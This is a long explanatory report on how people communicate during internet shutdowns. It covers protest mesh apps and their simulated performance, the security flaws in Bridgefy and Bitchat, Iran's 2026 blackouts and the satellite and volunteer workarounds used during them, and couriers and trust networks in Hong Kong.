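The simplest method is flooding, in which each phone passes everything it holds to every phone it meets. Suppose 100 phones are all in range of one another, each sends one message a minute, and each repeats every message once. That makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 transmissions a minute. In a very tight crowd, with five people per square metre, about 1,600 people stand within 10 metres of any one person. If they all used this method, there would be 2.56 million transmissions a minute. At 250 bytes per message, that is about 85 megabits per second, many times what a single Bluetooth connection can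 carry. Phones that transmit at the same moment on the same channel also garble each other's signals, and resending the messages causes more collisions.

Digest exchange tries to avoid the waste. Two phones first swap short summaries of the messages they hold, then send each other only what is missing. The usual summary is a Bloom filter, a string of bits in which each stored message switches on a few positions. A phone with 1,000 messages of 250 bytes holds 250 kilobytes, but a Bloom filter of about 1.25 kilobytes can summarise them. The filter wrongly shows about 1% of missing messages as present, and the phone doesn't receive those until it meets another phone.

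Clique routing reduces the number of phones that relay messages. Users form small groups, called cliques, each with a leader. Members send their messages to the leader, who exchanges digests with other leaders and passes back whatever arrives. In the static version, people choose the groups before the protest, so a member who gets separated from her leader is cut off.

*Amigo* (Inyangson, Radway and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dynamic version that forms new groups every five minutes. Phones use satellite positioning to find which three-metre square they are in. During the first minute, each phone announces how willing it is to lead, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the phones in a square follow the one with the highest number. They exchange messages for the other four minutes. An infiltrator's phone could announce 100 every time and discard the messages it receives. *Amigo* suggests choosing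 leaders at random as a defence but does not implement it.

### What the simulations found

Early results were encouraging. In *Strong Anonymity for Mesh Messaging*, Perry, Spang and colleagues (2022) modelled a system based on digest exchange. They concluded that it could serve 200 people each sending a message every 30 seconds, even under very pessimistic assumptions about crowding, and more than 3,000 people each sending one a minute under more realistic assumptions. In the model, messages took a few seconds to arrive in small protests and up to two minutes in very large ones. But the model left out collisions between radio transmissions, and it placed people on a grid without testing how movement would affect delivery.

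Inyangson and colleagues put both back in. They simulated 100 phones with a range of 10 metres for one hour, with each phone sending one short text a minute to a group of 25. They took several of the crowd patterns from a guide that Hong Kong protesters wrote in 2019. The table gives the share of messages delivered when each phone could store 5 megabytes. Digest exchange did as well as flooding in every pattern.

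| Crowd | Flooding | Static cliques | Dynamic cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 100% | 70.5% | 100% |
| Walking at random | 100% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Gathering around an event | 100% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Human chain | 100% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| March | 86.7% | 2.6% | 72.6% |
| Building a barricade | 27.1% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Facing a police line | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Flooding appears to do best here despite the jams. In the crowd that stood still, flooding lost 79% of its message packets and digest exchange lost 69%. Every message still got through, because phones sent each one so many times that some copy arrived. This took 423 million packets in an hour, against 13.6 million for dynamic cliques. A hundred phones could handle that much excess traffic, but Inyangson and colleagues expect it to cripple larger crowds. That seems likely, given how many packets collided, but they could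 not test it because a single run with 250 phones took a week on a powerful cloud computer, and runs with more than a few hundred crashed or failed to finish.

The method did worst at barricades and police lines, where protesters face the most danger, and the cause there was different. People stood ten metres or more apart, at the edge of the assumed range, so their phones rarely picked up each other's signals. The figures would probably be much better with a range of 20 metres.

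Schmidheiser and Radenkovic extended dynamic cliques in 2026. In their version, phones also record whom they have met and how full other phones' storage is, then send messages through well-connected people and around congested areas. They tested it on the same seven crowd patterns with 100 phones. It delivered about as many messages as dynamic cliques, or slightly more, and in some patterns needed about a quarter fewer hops.

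With 5 megabytes of storage, both methods delivered nearly everything except at the police line, where a message reached on average 18.5 of its 24 recipients, or 77%. The Amigo team had reported 0.6% for the same method, crowd and storage. The 2026 study started from Amigo's code with similar settings, and it notes the gap but does not explain it. Until someone explains it, the delivery rates for scattered crowds deserve little confidence.

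Storage also affected delivery. A hundred phones that each send 250 bytes a minute produce 25 kilobytes a minute, so a phone with 500 kilobytes set aside for messages fills that space in 20 minutes and starts deleting old ones. Inyangson and colleagues saw delivery fall sharply at about that point. With only 50 kilobytes, Schmidheiser and Radenkovic found that an average message on a march reached about 7 of 24 recipients with their method and 12 with flooding. Modern phones have gigabytes to spare, so an app can avoid this problem by storing more messages, but phones then take longer to exchange them.

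The delays are long for a protest. With plenty of storage, a message on a march took over a minute to reach its first recipient and about four minutes to reach 90% of the group, or over six in a human chain. This is fast enough to announce a new meeting place, but too slow to warn people that officers are coming round the corner. Flooding was quicker in the runs that included it, and reached the first person on a march in 17 seconds.

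Kamali and Barradas simulated a five-day blackout in a city of 156 square kilometres, with 600 users who each moved up to a kilometre an hour. When 2% of users were hostile and refused to pass on messages, a public message still reached over 90% of users within about 23 hours. Two phones could exchange messages whenever they were in the same 500-metre square, which is far beyond Bluetooth range and makes messages spread faster than they really would. But the simulation had only about four users per square kilometre, which slows the spread. Because these assumptions have opposite effects, a day is a rough guess at how long news takes to spread.

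*Cache to the Future* (Evans and Barradas, 2026) describes a system in which phones save useful web pages before a blackout and fetch them from one another during it. Each phone requests pages only from the phones it meets, which avoids flooding. Evans and Barradas tested the system on 75 days of real location data from 25,000 people in a Japanese city. Over a simulated two-month blackout, users could get the page they requested 75% of the time from a set of 100,000, and the median wait for the 10,000 most popular pages was under a day. That would suit someone who needs instructions for treating a wound at home. However, the location data had only one reading every half hour, so the researchers had to guess which people came close enough to connect.

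None of these studies measured a mesh during an actual protest. Members of the Amigo team told IEEE Spectrum that people who feel part of a crowd stand closer together and move more slowly than usual, and that the team needs better models of this behaviour. When some Hong Kong protesters tried the mesh app Bridgefy in 2019, it failed under the load of so many people.

### Tracking, impersonation and spam

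A mesh passes private messages through the phones of strangers, some of whom may work for the police. The most basic danger is tracking. If a phone always broadcasts the same identifier, an officer with a few receivers can record which identifiers appeared at which protests. If he then matches an identifier to a name just once, for example at a checkpoint, he can learn where that person has been.

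Impersonation can be worse on the day of a protest, because a protester may follow a message that seems to come from a trusted organiser into a street where the police are waiting. Spam is a cruder attack, in which anyone with a few phones can flood the mesh with junk messages until real ones are lost or arrive too late.

Bridgefy had all of these weaknesses. Developers had built such apps for places like music festivals and aeroplanes, where nobody expects a hostile government. Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues recount that after press reports from Hong Kong, people took up Bridgefy in protests in India, the United States, Zimbabwe and Belarus. Their August 2020 analysis showed that an attacker could track Bridgefy users, read their private messages, impersonate them, and disable phones across the network with one specially made message. Every message carried long-term identifiers for its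 sender and recipient.

Bridgefy then adopted the highly regarded encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal and kept advertising its own app to people at risk. In 2022 Albrecht examined Bridgefy again with two other cryptographers, Raphael Eikenberg and Kenneth Paterson. They found that an attacker could still read private messages by exploiting a gap between when the app checked a recipient and when it used the result. The flaw was in the code around Signal's protocol, not in the protocol itself. An attacker could also still impersonate people in the public channel and track them, and the company had only partly fixed the crash attack.

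Bitchat went through a similar episode faster. Within days of its release in July 2025, the security researcher Alex Radocea showed that an attacker could pose as one of a user's trusted contacts. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), a study of censorship and how people got round it, cites several reports from July 2025 of critical flaws in the app, including two that the developers had not known about. Dorsey added a warning that no outside expert had reviewed the app's security. The developers later rebuilt private messaging on the Noise protocol, an established framework for encrypted connections. This was an improvement, but Bitchat disclosed in 2026 that it still had not had an independent audit. Users therefore have no good way to judge whether flaws like those in Bridgefy remain.

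Researchers have designed safer systems, but the protections use up network capacity. In Perry and colleagues' design, every phone sends dummy messages at a fixed rate so that an eavesdropper cannot tell who is really writing, but the dummies compete with real messages for airtime. Schmidheiser and Radenkovic's routing is more efficient, but it needs lasting identifiers and a record of whom each phone has met, which they acknowledge in their 2026 paper is a danger to users.

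Group keys are another difficulty, because if the police seize a member's phone, the rest of the group has to switch to a new key that the seized phone does not have. With Amigo, a cheap phone can do the calculation for a group of 200 in under 26 milliseconds. But a member who never receives the update drops out of the group, and in the simulated marches and barricades, groups failed to keep their keys in sync whichever routing method the phones used.

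Spam and false rumours are also hard to stop without trust between users. In Anix, people vote on messages, and each phone counts only the votes of its owner's trusted contacts. In simulations where 2% of users were hostile, most voters endorsed 40 of 1,341 false messages when users were naive, and 204 of 1,368 when they were very naive. These figures depend on guesses about people's behaviour. Evans and Barradas point out that fear of informers can leave people unwilling to trust anyone, so a system built on trusted contacts may fail where it is needed most.

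Even perfect encryption would not hide that a phone is running a mesh app, because the app has to broadcast its presence to work. Kamali and Barradas warn that a very repressive government could arrest anyone found using one. Such arrests are physical enforcement, and it is far easier to arrest someone using a mesh app in a square than someone passing banknotes in a shop.

### Downloads and actual use

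Reports about mesh apps nearly always count downloads, because app stores can measure them and Bluetooth traffic is hard to measure. But someone may download an app out of worry or curiosity and never open it, or open it and find nobody in range. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, Reuters reported over a million downloads of Bridgefy, but we can't tell from that whether villagers or strikers relied on it.

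The 2025 paper by Schmidheiser and Radenkovic mentions that protesters in Nepal used Bitchat but does not give a number. One of the app's developers counted nearly 49,000 downloads from Nepal on 8 September 2025, the day the protests turned deadly. If that many users had been spread evenly over the Kathmandu valley, which covers roughly 600 square kilometres, there would have been about 80 per square kilometre. Each would have had on average 0.1 others within 20 metres, far below the 4.5 needed. A mesh across the city was therefore not possible, though one could have formed in a packed street if even 1% of the crowd had the app.

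Nepal had also banned social media platforms without cutting the internet. Bitchat can send messages over the internet as well as over Bluetooth, so some of its users were probably online.

People in Uganda downloaded Bitchat widely before the election of 15 January 2026, for which the government cut off the internet. The opposition candidate Bobi Wine had urged his supporters to install it, which has to be done before the connection goes. There is little evidence of how people then used it. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* mentions a claim that somebody had blocked Bluetooth, and with it Bitchat, but notes that the claim came without technical details or independent confirmation. Blocking Bluetooth on a large scale would be hard, because a jammer has to be near the phones it disrupts. In Evans and Barradas's simulations, an attacker had to jam 2,500 square kilometres, a quarter of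 the whole map, to do serious damage to their system. A small area, such as a single square, would be much easier to jam.

A government can act against the app itself, as India has done. In May 2023 it blocked 14 messaging apps, including the mesh app Briar, saying that militants in Kashmir used them. During protests in July 2026, the authorities imposed local internet shutdowns, and Bitchat reached a record number of daily users. The authorities also ordered GitHub, the website where Bitchat's developers publish its code, to remove the code.

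Daily user counts are better evidence than downloads, because daily users at least opened the app. But the figure doesn't separate people inside a shutdown area from people elsewhere who were curious or chatting online, and it doesn't show whether messages arrived. Users also have to be close together to form a working mesh, so a few thousand in one crowd could manage it when ten times as many scattered across a state could not.

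The GitHub order could do little to phones that already had the app, since they exchange messages without GitHub. Anyone who had copied the code could publish it elsewhere or build the app from it. Over time, the order could do more harm by making it harder for developers to work together and for outsiders to find and report flaws. For new users, app stores matter more than the code. Android owners can pass an app from phone to phone as a file, but iPhone owners in India depend on Apple's store. A government that persuades Apple and Google to drop a mesh app before a shutdown can stop most people who don't already have it from getting it, without sending anyone to the square.

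## What could Iranians still do when the whole country was disconnected?

In January 2026 the Iranian authorities cut off about 90 million people from the internet, text messages and, for a time, most phone calls. In late February they cut the internet again for 88 days. Mesh apps could help only where enough users were close together, so people also relied on smuggled satellite terminals, television dishes, servers inside the country and friends who knew how to set these up.

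### Earlier shutdowns

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic network of websites, banks and apps meant to run without a connection abroad. The authorities left it running during three earlier national shutdowns.

| Shutdown | Occasion | Length | What stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests | 6 to 7 days | Domestic network, limited global access |
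| September 2022 | Protests | About two weeks of nightly mobile cuts, roughly 100 hours in all | Fixed lines, and mobile data by day |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | About 60 hours at its worst, within two weeks of restrictions | Domestic network, some tools for getting past blocks |

These figures come from Filterwatch, a project of the US-based Miaan Group that monitors Iran's internet, and from *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. For June 2025, Filterwatch gives 60.5 hours and the paper gives about two weeks, probably because they count different degrees of disruption.

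People still had a way to communicate during each shutdown. In 2022 the authorities shut down mobile networks at night to hinder protesters while avoiding the cost of a full shutdown, and fixed-line traffic rose during those hours. In June 2025 they filtered traffic at the national gateway, which cut international traffic by 90% or more, but millions of people kept partial access to the global internet with help from groups that develop and share tools for evading censorship.

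### The cut of 8 January

Protests over the economy began in Tehran on 28 December 2025 and spread to other cities. From the next day the authorities slowed or cut connections near the demonstrations, for instance around Tehran's Grand Bazaar and universities, while other districts stayed online. Phones often showed a connection, but nothing loaded. Many Iranians get past the state's filters with a VPN, software that sends encrypted traffic through a server abroad, but these now often connected without carrying any data. By 4 January, human web traffic from Iran to the network company Cloudflare had fallen to about 35% of its peak. A public holiday on 2 January may explain some of the drop, but people had probably also given up on connections that barely worked.

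On 8 January the protests grew sharply. Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered the state company that runs the international gateways to cut the country off. Traffic began to collapse at about 8 p.m. in Tehran and had almost stopped by 10.15. The authorities also shut down the domestic network, text messages, mobile phones and landlines. Only about 3% of the devices that researchers abroad normally probe still responded, and landline calls occasionally got through.

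Engineers disconnected the country mostly by blocking traffic at the edge of the national network. About 98% of Iran's ordinary internet addresses stayed listed in the global routing tables, which tell other networks where to send data, so the authorities could later let particular services through without rebuilding anything.

The cut also stopped card terminals and cash machines from working, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), which cites *Wired*. Anyone without banknotes at home had to ask shopkeepers for credit or go without. The payment failures affected the government's supporters and opponents alike, whereas Myanmar's junta chose which accounts to close.

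Iranian officials still describe the domestic network as a safeguard against such failures. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the National Cyberspace Center, said in November 2026 that domestic banking, ride-hailing and messaging keep working when the international connection is down, according to Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026). This may be true when the authorities cut only the international connection, as in June 2025, but in January 2026 they turned off the domestic network too.

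The government needed a handful of cooperative managers to disconnect the country, far fewer people than it needs to police the streets. The authorities removed Alireza Rafiei, chief executive of the mobile operator Irancell, and replaced him with someone who has close ties to the defence ministry. Public reports said Rafiei had resisted the shutdown, but industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had only disagreed about the technical method.

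### The return, in stages

Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, and newsrooms and selected businesses got connections from the 16th. The domestic network returned around 17 January, at first mainly for government-verified accounts. Many people could reach Google Search by the 18th, but access to the global internet did not recover more broadly until 27 January. The authorities were apparently still adjusting their filters on the 25th and 26th, when traffic returned and vanished several times a day.

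Accounts of the shutdown's length therefore differ. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* gives about ten days, to 18 January. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the yearly survey of internet freedom by the rights organisation Freedom House, gives 20 days.

The authorities then ran the internet through an allowlist, which is much harder to get round than ordinary filtering. A new VPN can get through a filter until the censors notice it, but an allowlist blocks it from the start because nobody has approved it. The approved services included Google, Bing, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT, PlayStation and the code-sharing site GitHub. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X remained blocked without special tools, and WhatsApp, which had worked before January, no longer did. Some VPNs worked again after 27 January, so the authorities did not apply the allowlist perfectly. On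 12 February traffic was still at 58.9% of its earlier level.

A second list covered people. Officials, loyalists and some professionals held "white SIM cards", which give unrestricted access to the global internet. Filterwatch says the authorities cut off privileged SIM cards too on 8 January, but some loyal users evidently kept a connection. The fact-checking group Factnameh found that state-aligned news agencies such as Fars and Tasnim posted on Telegram and X throughout the shutdown. The Telegram channel of the office of Hassan Khomeini, a grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, resumed on 13 January, the day he publicly condemned the protests. The timing may be a coincidence, but a government that can turn each person's access on and off can use that access as a reward.

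### Why merchants had to come in person

Merchants in a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce could get access to the global internet if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. If applications were online, an applicant might use a borrowed identity card, much as fighters in Myanmar opened wallets in their friends' names, but a clerk can compare the card with the holder's face. The fixed address links the merchant to his traffic, and the pledge gives officials a named person to punish.

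The scheme is still non-physical coercion, though it depends on a physical meeting. Under ordinary filtering, officials have to look for evaders, but an allowlist blocks everybody at first, so people who want access come to the officials. A few clerks can then do work that might otherwise take many police officers.

An approved merchant can get around the scheme by sharing his connection with a neighbour. Officials could look for unusual traffic from his address, but they may not need to, because knowing they have his name may deter him. If he still shares, they can disconnect him remotely, but they need enforcers to punish him further.

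### Ways round the cut

#### Mesh apps

Some Iranians turned to Bitchat and to Noghteha, a version of it adapted for Iran. The app-statistics site AppBrain recorded more than 72,000 downloads of Noghteha between 8 and 10 January. Few people inside Iran could have reached an app store after the evening of the 8th, so many of these downloads were probably made before the cut, from abroad, or through satellite connections. Some people may also have passed the app from phone to phone, and the download figure would not include those copies.

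If all 72,000 users were in Tehran, which has about 9 million people in roughly 730 square kilometres, there would have been about 99 users per square kilometre. A phone with a range of 20 metres would then have had an average of 0.12 other users within reach, far too few for a mesh. But 72,000 is 0.8% of Tehran's population, about twice the share a mesh needs in a crowd with one person per square metre. Noghteha could therefore have linked a packed demonstration but not the city. Nobody has published evidence of how many messages it carried.

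Users also had little reason to trust Noghteha with their safety. Its developers have not published its code, and like Bitchat, it has had no independent security audit.

#### Starlink

Starlink could carry video out of the country. Civil society groups had helped to smuggle in around 50,000 terminals since 2022, or about one for every 1,800 Iranians, though nobody can verify the total. *Quiet efforts keep information flowing during Iran's digital blackout* (James, 2026) reports that activists put it in the tens of thousands. A terminal costs $500 to $600, but one can serve a whole building, and Starlink made its service free in Iran during the blackout. Filterwatch says that the terminals connected thousands of people in January.

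The authorities began heavy jamming on about 11 January. Jammers transmit noise on the frequencies the terminals use, and in some areas up to 80% of data packets were lost. At that rate, a terminal would have to send each packet five times on average to get one copy through. Most internet software would be slower still, because it sends data more slowly when packets are lost, to avoid congestion. A video call would fail, but a patient user might still get a short clip out. In other areas, jamming was lighter or absent.

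On 20 January the state broadcaster claimed that the authorities had cut about 40,000 Starlink connections. That would be four-fifths of the usual estimate, and no independent source has confirmed it. Four days later James still described satellite links as one of the main lifelines. Mehdi Yahyanejad, a co-founder of NetFreedom Pioneers, a US organisation that delivers terminals to Iran, told James that most photos and videos that emerge during shutdowns travel through Starlink.

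*Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) reports that the police also searched for dishes on homes in Tehran. People responded by sharing terminals and switching them on briefly. In March the intelligence ministry said it had seized hundreds of systems, which would be about 1% of the usual estimate of the total. But seizures can frighten people who never lose a terminal. Vesteinsson reports that one man died when the authorities violently arrested him on suspicion of having one. Jamming needs no contact with the user, but it worked unevenly, so the authorities still relied on searches and fear.

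#### Toosheh

NetFreedom Pioneers runs Toosheh, a service that sends files such as news, safety advice and security guides by satellite to ordinary television dishes. The user's television receiver records the broadcast onto a USB stick, and software on a computer turns the recording back into files. A receiving dish gives off no useful signal for the police to trace, and millions of Iranian homes already have one for foreign television, although dishes are illegal.

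But Toosheh is one-way, so a family can receive what others have chosen to send but cannot request anything else or send out a film of a shooting. US funding cuts also took it off the air for five months, and it resumed only in January. Nobody has published how many people used it then.

#### Messages over the domestic network

The largest group of people who got round the blackout probably did so within the domestic network. Filterwatch describes a decentralised messaging app that ran on servers volunteers had set up inside Iran and helped hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, communicate within the country. The app offered an alternative to state-approved messengers, which users expect the authorities to monitor.

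This seems to conflict with Filterwatch's own account that the authorities shut down the domestic network on 8 January. The messages were probably sent after that network came back on about 17 January, while most of the global internet stayed out of reach for another ten days. Filterwatch gives no dates for the messages, so this is an inference, but the app could hardly have reached so many people while its network was off.

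If so, these users benefited because the government had turned the domestic network back on for banking and for apps such as the ride-hailing service Snapp, and volunteers used it too. The authorities could have stopped the volunteers by blocking their servers one by one or by shutting everything down again, but a shutdown would also have stopped card payments.

#### Helpers

Most of these tools needed somebody to install them, explain them or set up a server. ASL19 and Gazzetta, two organisations that work on internet freedom, surveyed Iranians about the June 2025 shutdown and found that 76% of respondents had helped others, from recommending tools to setting them up. Filterwatch infers that Iran has millions of informal helpers. That may be too high, because a survey about evading a shutdown probably attracts people who already know how to do it. Even if there are fewer, one skilled relative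 can connect a whole family.

Helpers shared settings for proxies, servers that relay traffic past a block, through whatever channels remained, including Telegram and, according to some users, comments under articles on state-approved news sites. It was hard to know which settings were safe, since the police or criminals could post them too. Friends who set up a tool in person could vouch for it, and during the total cut they were often the only source of help.

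### The second blackout

Iran had been partly back online for a month when the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February. By about midday, most people had lost the global internet. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) describes the cut as neither total nor universal. Connectivity fell to about 1% of normal after a day. It was still about 2% in mid-April, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 49 days, connectivity at 2%, NetBlocks says* (2026), though some people could reach Google's search page.

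The government cited the war to justify the blackout, but ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) points out that the restrictions had begun as a response to the protests. Payande describes a 40-day military confrontation, and the blackout continued for about seven weeks after that. The domestic network seems to have stayed up for most of this time, but the authorities cut phone lines at times, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). One woman in Tehran could barely speak to her sons abroad for months.

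During this blackout, operators began selling approved access to the global internet through a package called "Internet Pro". It cost five times as much as ordinary service, and subscribers had to consent to surveillance. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that operators offered it to Chamber of Commerce members, technology companies and vetted merchants, among others. Many of these customers still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube. Filterwatch (2026) names the Secretariat of the Supreme National Security Council, which had ordered the previous shutdown in January, among the bodies behind the scheme.

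### What the blackouts cost, and why they ended

Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of about six. In January, reports put the loss to the economy at about 5 trillion tomans a day, or roughly $36 million at the exchange rate then of about 1.4 million rials (140,000 tomans) to the dollar. For the second blackout, Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't* gives $37.35 million a day in direct losses, or about $3.3 billion in all. Babel's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* gives just over $6 million a day, or about $530 million over 88 days. The lower figure appears to cover companies that lost their main sales and communication channels, so it may leave out much of the economy.

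These are losses to the economy, and they fall first on firms and households. The state loses taxes and some income from the telecoms companies it controls, but none of the estimates gives its share separately. If Iran's yearly output is about $350 billion, $37 million is around 4% of a day's output. A government that fears for its survival can bear that for a while, but a family that lives by selling dried fruit or handmade clothes online may not be able to bear its own losses.

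Cost probably did shorten the January cut. Filterwatch lists economic losses, domestic unrest and criticism from abroad among the pressures that led the authorities to restore some services from 17 January. They began with services the domestic economy depended on, such as banking, and then used the allowlist to recover more business while keeping most of the internet closed. Prakash had correctly predicted in January that cost would force the government to restore at least some services. But the savings from partial restoration may also have made the second blackout easier to sustain.

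The second blackout would probably have ended much sooner than day 88 if cost alone had decided the matter. The decision to restore access came after a public struggle inside the state. On 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy, which voted nine to two on 25 May to restore access. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) reports that a court suspended the committee's resolutions the next day, after complaints from four men, including Rasoul Jalili, a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace. Jalili had argued on television for compulsory identification and different levels of access for different groups. The restoration went ahead despite the suspension.

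The president's office then published a national survey in which only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were, while 51.2% wanted a return to conditions before January and 37.7% wanted unrestricted access. The most commonly mentioned harm was damage to business and income, at 47.5%. Iranians may not answer such questions freely, and the president's side published results that supported its decision. But fear would normally push answers towards support for the restrictions, so the opposition is probably real.

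Access came back slowly. One monitoring service put network capacity at 86% of its earlier level, but by 28 May international traffic had reached only about 60% of its level before 8 January. Many devices were online but could do little, because the authorities had slowed connections and interfered with the technical systems that websites and VPNs rely on. Google's text-message codes also stopped reaching people in Iran, so some users who had been offline for three months could not log in to their accounts.

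### Iran at the end of 2026

Aghamiri said in November that the restrictions would continue, to protect people's "psychological security" from American and Israeli influence. The two largest mobile operators raised their prices by up to 40% in October, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%*. Internet Pro still seemed to be on sale to some customers after access was restored in May, and Filterwatch expects it to remain available for future shutdowns.

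Most people still evade the filters. By some estimates, reported in TechRadar's *Firefox's built-in VPN outage in Iran*, about nine in ten Iranian internet users rely on a VPN, although unauthorised VPNs have been illegal since February 2024. In November one popular free VPN stopped working because its provider, Mozilla, had suspended it while investigating abuse by other apps. People who evade a censor often depend on companies abroad that may switch off a service for unrelated reasons.

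Tehran also has two-hour power cuts three times a week, which cut off phones, terminals and routers without batteries. The rial has fallen to 3 million to the dollar. El Nuevo Día's *La guerra agrava la crisis de servicios básicos en Irán* (2026) reports that the authorities fear new protests on the anniversary of those in January, though it is unclear whether people would go out in large numbers again.

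### The killings

The security forces killed thousands of people in January, but estimates of the toll vary widely. In late January the government put it at 3,117 and blamed "terrorists" for most of the deaths. HRANA, a US-based group that documents individual cases, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still examining thousands more. *Time* magazine reported that health ministry officials had put the toll for 8 and 9 January alone at as many as 30,000. Vesteinsson also cites estimates of up to 30,000 deaths and says the authorities imprisoned around 50,000 people, some only for posting criticism online.

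The government had an interest in reporting a low death toll and blaming others. HRANA's count is a minimum because it includes only deaths it has evidence for, and the blackout stopped families and hospitals from sending any. The highest estimates are based on unnamed officials and extrapolation. The toll was probably well above the official one, but the evidence is not enough to determine whether it was closer to 7,000 or 30,000.

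Protesters' videos, sent out through Starlink, showed security forces firing on demonstrators in Tehran. Human rights organisations identified the shooters as members of the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij (a volunteer militia under the Guards) and the police. Scattered reports described conscripts whom the authorities punished for refusing to fire, but no confirmed account describes a whole unit that refused or changed sides. The blackout may have hidden some refusals and prevented others, since a soldier is more likely to refuse if he knows that others are doing so. Still, enough men were willing to shoot that the government did not need machines to do it.

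### Silence or violence

The street protests shrank after the killings, but it is hard to separate their effect from the blackout's because the two came within hours of each other. The authorities cut the network on the evening of 8 January, when the crowds were at their largest, and the worst killing took place that night and the next.

At first, people could still protest during the blackout because they already knew when to gather. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, had called in advance for demonstrations at 8 p.m. on 8 and 9 January. Arranging the next demonstration was harder, and people had to decide whether to go out without knowing how many others would or how many had died.

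Some protests continued into February, but none after the reconnection on 27 January matched the scale of those on 8 January. This suggests that violence and arrests did more than the blackout to reduce the protests, since large crowds should have returned with the network if lost communication had been the main obstacle. It doesn't rule out the blackout as a cause, however. Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp were still blocked, many organisers were in prison, and war broke out a month later, before anyone could see whether the movement would recover.

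Iran's earlier shutdowns do not show whether cutting the network or killing protesters ends protests either, because the two rose and fell together. In 2019 the authorities combined a near-total shutdown with killing on a large scale, and the protests ended within days. In 2022 they cut mobile networks only at night and killed fewer people, about 500 by rights groups' counts, and the protests lasted for months. In June 2025 there was a shutdown but no protest movement to stop. Separating the two effects would require protests met with mass killing while the network stayed open, or with a total shutdown and no killing, and Iran has had neither.

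The blackout and the shooting made each other more effective. With phones down, a wounded protester's friends could not call for help, and neighbours could not warn one another where the Guards were. Footage reached the outside world in fragments, which delayed any response from abroad and made it easier for officials to call real videos fakes. The killings made people afraid to use a Starlink terminal or go out to deliver a message. The government imposed one of the most complete communications blackouts ever, yet still sent armed men into the streets the same night. It may have thought the blackout would not be enough, or it may not have wanted to wait to see whether it would be.

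## How do people organise through couriers and personal trust?

When Iran lost phone and internet service in January 2026, people who needed help could often turn only to friends they could reach on foot. Members of a movement can use such ties to carry messages, hand out leaflets and gather at places everyone already knows. Officials cannot shut these methods down remotely, but the methods are slow, and one informer can ruin them.

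### Couriers, paper and familiar places

Suppose a strike committee wants to send its plan to a town 300 kilometres away over bad roads. A motorcyclist needs a day to deliver it and another to bring back the reply. If the committee changes the date after he leaves, it has to send a second rider and hope he arrives in time.

Each handover also risks exposing the plan, perhaps because the recipient is an informer. If that risk is 5% each time, the chance that ten handovers all go safely is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty handovers it is 36%. This assumes that the risks are independent, but a new checkpoint on the only road endangers every courier who uses it that day.

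A single trusted rider who makes the whole trip cuts the handovers to one, but he knows the people at both ends, and the police may force him to name them. In a chain of ten people, each knows only his neighbours. The police have more chances to catch someone, but whoever they catch can tell them less.

Mistakes are harder to correct by word of mouth than on a network. Someone who posts the wrong meeting time online can correct it in the same place, but a spoken correction has to reach everybody who heard the mistake, and nobody has a list of them. A written note keeps the wording intact, but the police can use it as evidence if they find it.

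Leaflets and posters can reach strangers without recording who reads them, though the people who print and distribute them take a risk. People who already know when and where to gather may not need to send a message. In Leipzig in 1989, opponents of the East German government gathered on Mondays after prayers at St Nicholas Church, and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched. The police also knew the time and place, so gathering this way works best when the crowd is too large to stop or the police are unwilling to shoot.

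Affinity groups, whose few members know one another personally and act together, usually do the riskier work. A group can admit new people only as fast as its members come to trust them.

### Hong Kong kept its internet

In June 2019 hundreds of thousands of people in Hong Kong marched against a bill that would have let the city extradite suspects to mainland China. The government withdrew the bill that autumn, but by then protesters also wanted free elections and an inquiry into police violence, and the protests went on.

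Some of the Hong Kong protesters' best-known methods helped them avoid leaving records. Most people in the city pay for the underground with an Octopus card, which logs each journey. Protesters queued to buy single tickets with cash so that the police could not use card records to place them at a march, although stations have cameras and most protesters carried phones. Others used AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby iPhones, to offer leaflets to visitors from the mainland, where censors had blocked news of the protests. Silicon Republic's *What is Bridgefy?* (2019) describes activists meeting in a park and sharing tips through the chat feature of a mobile game. When the police arrived, the activists said they were there to play the game.

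Protesters stood in lines several streets long and passed helmets, umbrellas and water to the front by hand. They asked for supplies with hand signals, which still worked when the mobile network was overloaded. Two fingers moving like blades meant scissors, and arms circling the head meant helmets. People passed each signal down the line by copying it, but the signals could only express what everyone had learned beforehand.

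The authorities never imposed a general internet shutdown on Hong Kong. They had broad emergency powers, which they used in October 2019 to ban face masks, and a government adviser had said publicly that they might restrict the internet. But a shutdown would have been very costly for an international financial centre. Protesters' mesh apps were therefore largely a precaution. Bridgefy's chief executive claimed more than 75,000 downloads from Hong Kong in one week in August 2019, and the app might have helped in crowds that overwhelmed the mobile network. However, it had security flaws, and none of the protesters researchers later interviewed had managed to use it.

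### How protesters decided whom to trust

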